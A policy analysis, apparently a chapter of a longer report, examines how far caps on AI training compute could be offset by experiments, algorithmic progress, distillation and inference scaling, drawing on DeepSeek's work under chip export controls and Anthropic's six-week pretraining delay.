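Developers also use small runs to choose between designs. They train the old and new designs at several sizes, fit a curve to each and extend both curves to the size they plan to build. For its largest Llama 3.1 model, Meta used runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to choose the number of parameters for a final run that used nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

A single small comparison can give the wrong answer. In this invented example, design A starts with the lower loss, but design B improves slightly faster. The figures show the loss above the floor E.

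| Computation, relative to the smallest run | Design A | Design B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | A |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.83 | A |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 | A, barely |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.36 | B |

Design A wins all three of the smaller comparisons, but its lead shrinks from 10 per cent to 5 per cent and then almost to nothing. That trend gives a developer reason to expect B to win at full size, but the difference at 100 is so small that chance variation between runs could hide it. A design's lead may shrink as A's does if the design gives a small model a useful shortcut, because a larger model with more data can learn the same thing without help.

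Scaling laws based on small training runs have given developers poor advice about large ones. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of a larger computing budget on more parameters. Hoffmann's team later found that developers should increase parameters and data equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced the mistake to the small size of the 2020 models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model. The two recipes are about equally efficient in the range that the 2020 team tested, and they diverge only in larger runs.

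The standard formula gives an estimate of how much computation the mistake wastes. For a run with 1,000 times the computation of the billion-parameter model above, the 2020 advice would be to use about 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much data. The formula predicts a loss of 2.07 for that run, compared with 2.00 for a balanced run. A balanced run could reach 2.07 with about a quarter of the computation.

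Small tests can also identify the better design but greatly underestimate its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one called the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gave an advantage of about 77-fold. Most of the smaller changes they tested gave the same advantage at every scale, so developers could judge those from small runs. However, their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the 77-fold figure is itself an extrapolation from small runs.

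They also found that the gains from separate changes overlap. Multiplying those gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining the changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Developers therefore have to test the whole combination before a full run, usually at a larger scale than they used for each change.

### How much computing goes into experiments

A cap on individual training runs does not restrict these experiments unless one of them exceeds the threshold. The best available estimates suggest that developers spend far more on experiments and other research than on the final runs that produce their models. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

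| Company | Spending period | Research and development (R&D) computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese, disclosed their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and would be about 12 per cent without them. MiniMax's share might also be higher because a company behind the leaders can copy what worked and skip many experiments, but Z.ai's figure doesn't fit that explanation.

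The OpenAI estimate, the only one for a leading developer, is based on press reports of the company's finances. The reported figures were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it counted $2 billion of research computing in 2024. It then estimated the cost of each released model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000–100,000 H100 chips running for 90–165 days at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of OpenAI's final-run spending.

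These are shares of spending, but training thresholds are set in operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's experiments got half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs' share of operations would be about 18 per cent rather than 9.6 per cent. The estimate is also two years old, but it is still a reasonable guess that final runs take between a tenth and a fifth of a leading developer's R&D computing.

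Final training runs make up a smaller share of all computing, because developers also need chips to serve their users. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, which lowers the final runs' share to about 7 per cent of its total computing costs. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, which Epoch AI counts as R&D computing, and $2.7 billion on serving users that year.

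If a cap stopped the final runs, developers could use the chips for more experiments, but the extra experiments would add little. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a simple model makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D computing^0.45

If final runs had taken 9.6 per cent of the R&D budget and developers spent that share on experiments instead, computing for experiments would rise by about 11 per cent and software progress by about 5 per cent. The computing that developers already used for experiments matters much more, since the cap did not limit it. Tadepalli therefore argues that the importance of experiments favours rules that restrict R&D computing.

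A strict cap would also prohibit some experiments. A developer preparing a 10^26 FLOP run might rehearse it at a fiftieth of the size, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. Other experiments would remain legal but become less useful. For example, a trial that shows how to keep a huge run from failing is of little use to a company that is not allowed to start one. The 80–90 per cent of R&D computing outside final runs therefore measures how much work a cap permits, and the offset share could be well below that.

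### A forecast without the model

Like calibrated weapons codes, these forecasts become less reliable the further they go from the data they are based on. AI developers have the advantage of being able to keep collecting data below the cap, and a newcomer could cheaply start collecting its own. Large runs from before the cap would also help check forecasts, at least at first.

That archive would age much like the nuclear one. Suppose developers spent ten years under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and changed their training methods several times. They would have many small runs with the new methods, but their only very large runs would have used the old ones. They could check whether a forecast held from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, but not whether a new method failed at 10^26 or worked much better there. As with the S-curve, abilities that no smaller model had shown would be the hardest to predict.

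The forecasts also replace less than weapons simulations do, because a training run produces the model itself. A developer that accurately forecasts a forbidden model's performance still can't sell the model, use it for research or study how it behaves, though the forecast may give it a stronger motive to lobby against the cap. The offset share may be close to 1 for predicting loss and fairly high for predicting familiar test scores, but it is zero for supplying the larger model's abilities.

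## Can a capped AI capability be reached with less training compute?

A forecast cannot replace a forbidden model, but a better training method might let developers build an equally capable one legally. A compute threshold limits the number of operations in a training run, regardless of what the resulting model can do. If developers learn to reach the same capability with a hundredth of the computation, they can train the model under a cap that would once have stopped them.

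### How long a cap lasts

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^25 in a year and 10^25 in two years. The time until that capability fits under a cap is

years = ln(computation needed today / cap) / ln(yearly factor)

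*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the cap is 10^24, the requirement has to fall 100-fold, which takes about 4.2 years at a factor of 3 and 1.1 years at a factor of 60. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), so this example describes models close to the present frontier.

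The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and others studied models from 2012 to 2023. They covered only pre-training, so they missed the gains from reinforcement learning and other later stages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a similar factor of about 4 in 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated about 3.5 from the length of the software tasks that models could complete. Ho and colleagues estimated 6, with a range of 1 to 50, from their combined scale of benchmark scores.

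The high estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who also led the proposal for a 10^24 limit. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the training compute needed to match an existing score falls. For each of several scores, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute over time. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave nearly 60, pulled up by one score with a fall of about 30,000-fold a year. Scher's own guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

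Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. A critic commenting on Scher's post also suspected that later models were better tuned to the tests, but agreed that an estimate of 3 was too low for catching up. Under a new cap, developers would at first be catching up with existing models. Once they had matched those, they would have no leader to copy, and the lower estimates would be a better guide.

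All these estimates rest on little data, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 and 2025 estimates, concedes that the 2024 estimate ignored differences in quality between companies' methods in the same year, which could make it far too high or too low.

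| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Years for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, 2019–2025 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.7 |
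| Scher, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.1 |

Most of this erosion comes from methods developers would have found without a cap, so it isn't displacement. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, a run's effective computation (its actual computation multiplied by the efficiency gain) grows 15-fold a year. A cap that stopped the growth in run size would leave only the threefold efficiency gain, which developers would have to raise to 15-fold to offset the loss completely.

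Moving the chips from banned final runs to experiments would offset only a small part of the ban's effect. In Tadepalli's model, it would speed up software progress by about 5 per cent, which raises a yearly factor of 3 to about 3.2. Measured in factors of ten, this offsets 3 per cent of the ban's effect, or 13 per cent if the yearly factor starts at 60. Neither offset figure includes any staff and money that companies would move into efficiency research because they could no longer build larger models.

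### Inventing new methods with few chips

Developers need computing power to discover better methods, so a strict enough cap might also slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025) tested this against the historical record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restricting AI development, so the main finding was unwelcome there.

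Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their direct predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the operations (FLOP) used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. The Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in about 11 hours. The original team used one machine with eight older chips.

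Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these perform the same mathematics faster or with less memory, so researchers don't have to train a model to show that the result is as good. Developing them may still require many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among processors, took almost no computation to develop but required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

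Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under two kinds of cap. One limited a researcher's total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. That number is several hundred times below the proposed limit of 10^24. The other cap limited a researcher's hardware to the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Either cap would have allowed about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The caps in the study were also much stricter than a training threshold, because they counted all of a researcher's experiments together.

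However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the total used in experiments grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). The speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. Chip performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. A limit of 10^24 FLOP on total experiments would then start to matter. A limit on each training run would block fewer innovations, because researchers divide the total among many runs.

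Barnett acknowledged several gaps in the data. Published papers leave out failed experiments and early trials, so the actual compute used was higher. The estimates cover only the paper that introduced an idea, not the work it built on or later tests showing that it worked at large scale. They also leave out post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret. Some papers did not give enough detail for an estimate, and companies may avoid disclosing their hardware. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

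Researchers in these years had plenty of computing power and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier and chosen ideas that needed little compute to test. The study therefore makes its caps look more restrictive than they would have been. It also leaves out failures and large-scale tests, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

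### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count also treats every innovation as equally valuable. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much each one helped, and found that a few innovations account for most of the progress. The 2024 estimate by Ho and others implied that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team could account for a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year, and divided it into three parts:

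352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design accounts for the factor of 352 at the computing budgets of 2023. The correction to the 2020 scaling advice accounts for a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together account for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88 per cent of the total, and both grow with the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, the decade's progress amounted to a factor of only about 20, less than the improvement in computer chips over a similar period.

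As an invented example, suppose training is capped at 10^24 FLOP, and a new method multiplies effective compute by 8 at that scale and by 32 at 10^26 FLOP. With the new method, a run at the cap matches an old-method run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while an uncapped rival's run at 10^26 FLOP matches one of 3.2 × 10^27. Both developers benefit, but the rival's lead in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 400-fold.

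Measured rates of progress may therefore overstate what developers could achieve at a fixed scale. Part of the measured yearly gain came from using the Transformer in ever larger runs, which a cap would stop. A cap could also lead developers to discard good ideas, since small tests can favour the wrong design. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying he had seen many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

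This is consistent with Barnett's result. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, but most of its value came later, from large training runs. Barnett's caps would have allowed the discovery but prevented developers from using it fully.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Gundlach's team used fewer than 10^17 FLOP for each LSTM run and extrapolated to about 100,000 times as much compute, so a small error in the slope would change the estimate of 352 considerably. The team took its figures for data quality from other studies and did not cover reasoning models. The estimate of 352 applies at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the proposed 10^24 limit, so developers under that limit would keep all of this advantage and lose only its further growth.

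Better data may be more useful to a capped developer than better methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data alone cut the computation needed for a given test result by a factor of 12, and newer methods alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using the latest of both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. At that rate, the computation needed would fall 100-fold in just over ten years.

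Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. If so, a cap that keeps models small would preserve the gains from data selection. But most of their datasets were selected from the same collection of web pages, and developers cannot keep improving a fixed collection indefinitely. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which could extend the supply.

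Their runs used 100,000 times less computation than the proposed limit allows. Epoch AI compared two models trained closer to that limit. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much computation as GPT-3 in 2020, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which implies that the computation needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 2 to 5 each year. At that rate, a 100-fold fall would take between 2.9 and 6.6 years. OpenAI may have used larger models to produce some of the training material, so progress without such help could be slower. Even so, a factor of 2 to 5 a year is a better guess for developers held at 10^24 FLOP than the higher rates Scher measured.

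### Getting more from a finished model

Developers can also improve a model without a larger pre-training run by using more computation when the finished model runs, which is called inference scaling. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. According to a 2025 estimate cited by Epoch AI, early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times as much pre-training. A reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore match an ordinary model trained with 10^25 FLOP on such tasks.

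This gain requires extra compute for every answer. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. With 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16. Fifty million of the longer answers take 10^24 operations, as many as the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would permit. Inference scaling is therefore a better substitute for training compute when a developer wants to solve a few hard scientific problems than when it serves millions of users. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of inference require large clusters, inspectors may already be monitoring the buildings that house them.

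Further training of an existing model can produce an even larger jump. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but Ho and colleagues scored them at 1.77 and 2.51. Their data also show how much capability rises when developers increase computation without changing their methods:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training computation) + constant

On that basis, the gap of 0.74 corresponds to e^(0.74/0.168), or about 80 times more training compute. The constant 0.168 is an average of three model families, and using the highest and lowest values gives a range from 40 to nearly 500 times. The estimate also combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, since o3 was scored at a high reasoning setting. If a cap counts only new training, developers could keep improving the large models they already have.

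In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes using about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition, while the same base model trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47 per cent. If each example averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the proposed limit.

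Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. Under a cap, the best teachers would be the large models trained before the rule, which Barnett's plan would let developers keep running. A company could use them to make smaller, cheaper models that are almost as good, but it could not expect these to go far beyond their teachers. The offset share of distillation is therefore high for spreading existing abilities and close to zero for creating new ones. Developers could also split a forbidden training run across many small sites, but that would be a secret violation rather than a substitute.

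### AI systems as researchers

Developers increasingly use AI models to look for better methods. If a model can get the same knowledge from fewer experiments, a limit on computing power restricts research less. Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of what that could be worth. Suppose AI systems made every experiment twice as informative. Software progress would then speed up by a factor of

2^0.45 ≈ 1.37

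The yearly reduction in the training compute needed would rise from a factor of 3 to about 4.5, so a 100-fold reduction would take 3.1 years instead of 4.2. The speed-up would also happen without a cap, so only the part that a cap encouraged would count as displacement.

Models still have trouble judging which research projects are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had given confident judgements. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. The test covers safety research, so it is only indirect evidence about the search for more efficient training.

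Some useful research needs little of this judgement. In data selection, for example, a researcher can filter a dataset in many ways and train a small model on each version. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could make much of this progress by trial and error. A cap on large runs would allow all of this work. A successor to the Transformer is less likely to come from such a search. Epoch AI's analysis also predicts that being unable to enlarge their training runs would slow automated researchers, though perhaps not enough to prevent a rapid acceleration.

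### Would money and talent leave?

The erosion calculation assumes that research continues at its present pace. A long pause might slow research even if governments did not restrict it, because investors and talented people would move to other industries. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this. After American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s, the industry shrank and reactor designs changed slowly for decades.

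Whitfill and colleagues provide a way to test the argument. In their model, efficiency improves in step with the computing power available for experiments:

growth rate of efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental computing

Here λ measures how strongly research responds to more computing, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computing for experiments grows half as fast, efficiency also grows half as fast. In a version that includes researchers, progress slows by the same proportion if the number of researchers and the amount of computing both grow more slowly.

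If experimental computing stopped growing altogether, research would continue but each further gain would take longer. The equation then gives

efficiency after t years = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor before the freeze. With β at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a 100-fold gain takes about 16 years instead of 4.2 at a starting factor of 3. At a starting factor of 60 it takes 4.4 years instead of 1.1. A freeze therefore makes the cap last about four times as long in either case.

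Actual cuts in research computing would slow research further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long international limits on AI could last, assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress. By the same rule, a company that lost three-quarters of its research computing would progress half as fast. A 3-fold yearly gain would fall to 1.7-fold, and a 100-fold gain would take 8.4 years. The rule is an assumption, but its exponent of 0.5 is close to the 0.45 that Tadepalli used.

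Whether this happens in time depends on how quickly people and money leave. At present rates, the training compute needed for a given capability falls 100-fold in one to four years. Under a cap on training runs, companies would keep the chips they already own and could still sell access to existing models. They would also have more reason to study efficiency, since it would be one of the few legal ways left to build a better model. Research spending might therefore rise for the first year or two.

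Investors might lose patience if the wait were long. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need a 66-fold gain in training efficiency to train a new model equal to GPT-5, if the estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for that model is right. This would take nearly four years if efficiency tripled each year, but only about one year if it rose 60-fold. Investors are therefore most likely to leave if algorithmic progress is already slow. Their leaving would be most needed to support a cap if progress is fast, but developers could then catch up with the old frontier before many investors had given up.

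A government could also pay researchers to stay. The United States did this for its weapons scientists after 1992, when they could no longer test, and a state that considered AI vital to its security would have a similar motive. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. Losing human researchers would also matter less if AI systems could do their work. A model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without another large training run.

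## What happened when AI developers lacked chips or delayed a training run?

No government has yet capped training runs, so estimates of what a cap would do come mostly from trends and small experiments. But some developers have already gone without computing power they wanted. Chinese companies have worked under American chip controls since October 2022, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily postponed a large training run.

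### What the chip controls restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that both reached a certain arithmetic speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. As with the earlier limits on supercomputers, a manufacturer could design a product just below the threshold. Nvidia cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the H800.

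In October 2023 the department dropped the test for links and judged chips on computing performance alone, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia then offered the H20, which trained models at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but had fast memory that suited it to running finished models. The US government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese developers have therefore faced a shortage that has varied in severity but has never been a complete cut-off.

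### How DeepSeek trained on restricted chips

The best-documented response is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s and described in a technical report in December 2024. Five months earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1-405B, trained on up to 16,000 unrestricted H100s. V3 outperformed Llama 3.1-405B on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The figures below come from the two companies, except the last row, which is derived from the other rows.

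| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | About 16 trillion |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 2.7 million | 30.8 million |
| Operations per chip per second | 3.4 × 10^14 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

Nearly all of the saving came from needing fewer operations. DeepSeek used a design called a mixture of experts, which divides most of the model into small sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Most layers of V3 have 256 of these experts and run eight of them for each token, plus one more that always runs. Training computation depends on the parameters used for each token, so the standard formula gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

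Achieving the equal figures in the last row took a good deal of engineering. A mixture-of-experts model constantly sends data between chips, which the H800 did badly. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to move data, and arranged the work so that chips calculated while they waited for data. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's top speed.

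Another DeepSeek method compresses the data a model stores about the earlier part of a text. In DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, it reduced this data by 93 per cent compared with the company's previous large model. The method mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

DeepSeek said that training V3 cost $5.6 million, which many commentators mistook for the cost of developing the model. The figure excluded the company's earlier research and trial runs, which make up most of the spending at other developers.

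### Did scarcity produce these methods?

Some of DeepSeek's techniques clearly owe something to the chip export controls. An engineer with unrestricted H100s has little reason to spend months working around slow links between chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip ban, not money. Meta, which had plenty of chips, chose a conventional design for Llama 3.1 because it said this made training more stable. It switched to a mixture of experts, which is harder to train, in 2025. Scarcity may well have pushed DeepSeek to adopt that design sooner.

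But the main ideas came from companies that were not short of chips. Google researchers developed the modern mixture of experts in 2017. In February 2024 Google said Gemini 1.5 Pro, which uses this design, matched its largest earlier model with less training computation. The American start-up Inflection AI trained a model with 8-bit arithmetic on 5,000 H100s in 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose efficiency gains Epoch AI measured, uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters for each token. Most of the innovations Barnett counted in DeepSeek-V3 also came from outside DeepSeek.

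The pace of improvement was not unusual either. V3 took about a sixth of the estimated computation of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. If the two models were equally good, the computation needed for a model of that quality fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. The true rate was higher because V3 was the better model, but a factor of 3 is at the bottom of the range that researchers have estimated for the whole industry. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He runs a competitor and supports the controls, but the figures above are consistent with his claim.

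Most of these efficiency gains would therefore probably have appeared without the controls, so they don't count as displacement. The exception is the work on communication between chips, which made up for what Nvidia had removed from the H800 and was worth much less to anyone with better hardware.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Chinese AI developers are short of computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded its computing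 capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

The gap in capability is much smaller. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark scale, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) took to match a leading proprietary model's score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon is not short of chips.

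Such figures depend on the benchmarks used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warned in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using a single set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Once every good model scores near the top of an old benchmark, it no longer measures the real differences between them.

A rough calculation indicates how much of the handicap Chinese developers have made up. Suppose they trained with a ninth of the computation but had the same methods as the Americans at the same time. If the leaders' effective computation grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, the expected lag is

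ln(9) / ln(15) = 0.81 years

or about ten months. A lag of seven months would mean that they had recovered about 30 per cent of the handicap, and a lag of three months about 70 per cent. The calculation treats a national total as if it applied to each training run, and a Chinese company could narrow that difference by concentrating its chips on one model. Nor did the export controls cause the whole nine-to-one gap, since American companies also had far more money to spend.

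Better methods are also only one of the ways in which Chinese developers could have caught up:

- **Stockpiles.** DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began.
- **Smuggling.** The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before.
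- **Rented computing.** The export rules mainly covered the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could usually rent time on the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia.
- **Distillation.** OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs.

All four shorten the lag without any new training method, so the 30–70 per cent figure overstates what efficiency achieved. Smuggling is also evasion, which better enforcement could reduce.

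Distillation matters most for predicting the effect of a general cap, because it works only while somebody else is ahead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to distil and worse methods to steal. The short Chinese lag would therefore be a poor guide to how fast the leaders could progress under a cap that bound everyone. However, the chip controls were harsher than a training cap in one respect, because they also reduced the computing available for experiments and for serving customers. Chinese developers still stayed within about a year of the frontier most of the time.

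### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security around its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to the passage reprinted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

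Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to safety and security projects, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Separately, it is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

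Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that it would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours much stronger limits, reached a far lower figure. In its model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thought the model was underestimating the effect by a small amount. Taking six weeks as 42 days, the share of the delay that disappears is

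1 − 3/42 = 93 per cent to 1 − 2/42 = 95 per cent

If the true effect were five days, the share would still be 88 per cent.

Lifland and Amodei can both be right because they were describing different dates. Anthropic's next model may come out several weeks late, and the more dangerous models after it may still come out almost on time.

### Why the forecast effect is so small

In the AI Futures model, developers make progress mainly by running experiments, and AI systems do a growing share of that research. Computing power in the model grows by about 180 per cent a year regardless of progress. AI systems also get better at judging which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste. At the 2025 pace of progress, it improves by three standard deviations a year, the gap between an average researcher and roughly the best in a thousand. These assumptions appear in *AI Takeoff* (2026),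 a LessWrong post by ronbodkin that builds on the model.

Lifland's estimate assumes that research continues while the large run is delayed. When the run starts in January, it can use methods that have improved for another six weeks. If efficiency triples every year, each operation is about 13 per cent more productive than it would have been in November. If efficiency grows 60-fold every year, the gain is 60 per cent. The lasting loss is the help that the new model would have given Anthropic's researchers during the weeks when they had to use an older one. If that help would have made research 6 per cent faster, losing it for 42 days sets research back by about two and a half days.

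Very little of the 93–95 per cent is therefore displacement, since Anthropic would have carried on with its research anyway. Only extra experiments on chips reserved for the large run would count. At the 5 per cent speed-up that Tadepalli's model implies, six weeks of these experiments would add about two days of progress. The other 37 days or so would not have been lost in any case, if the AI Futures Project is right that its milestones depend so little on when one run starts.

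The same group's results for other measures support this explanation. The group predicts a delay of about two to four weeks if developers kept each new model out of capabilities research for its first 14 days. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) expect a delay of about a year from capping the share of computing used for that research. Both rules would slow the research directly, whereas the postponed run does not affect most of it.

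### A forecast about a short delay

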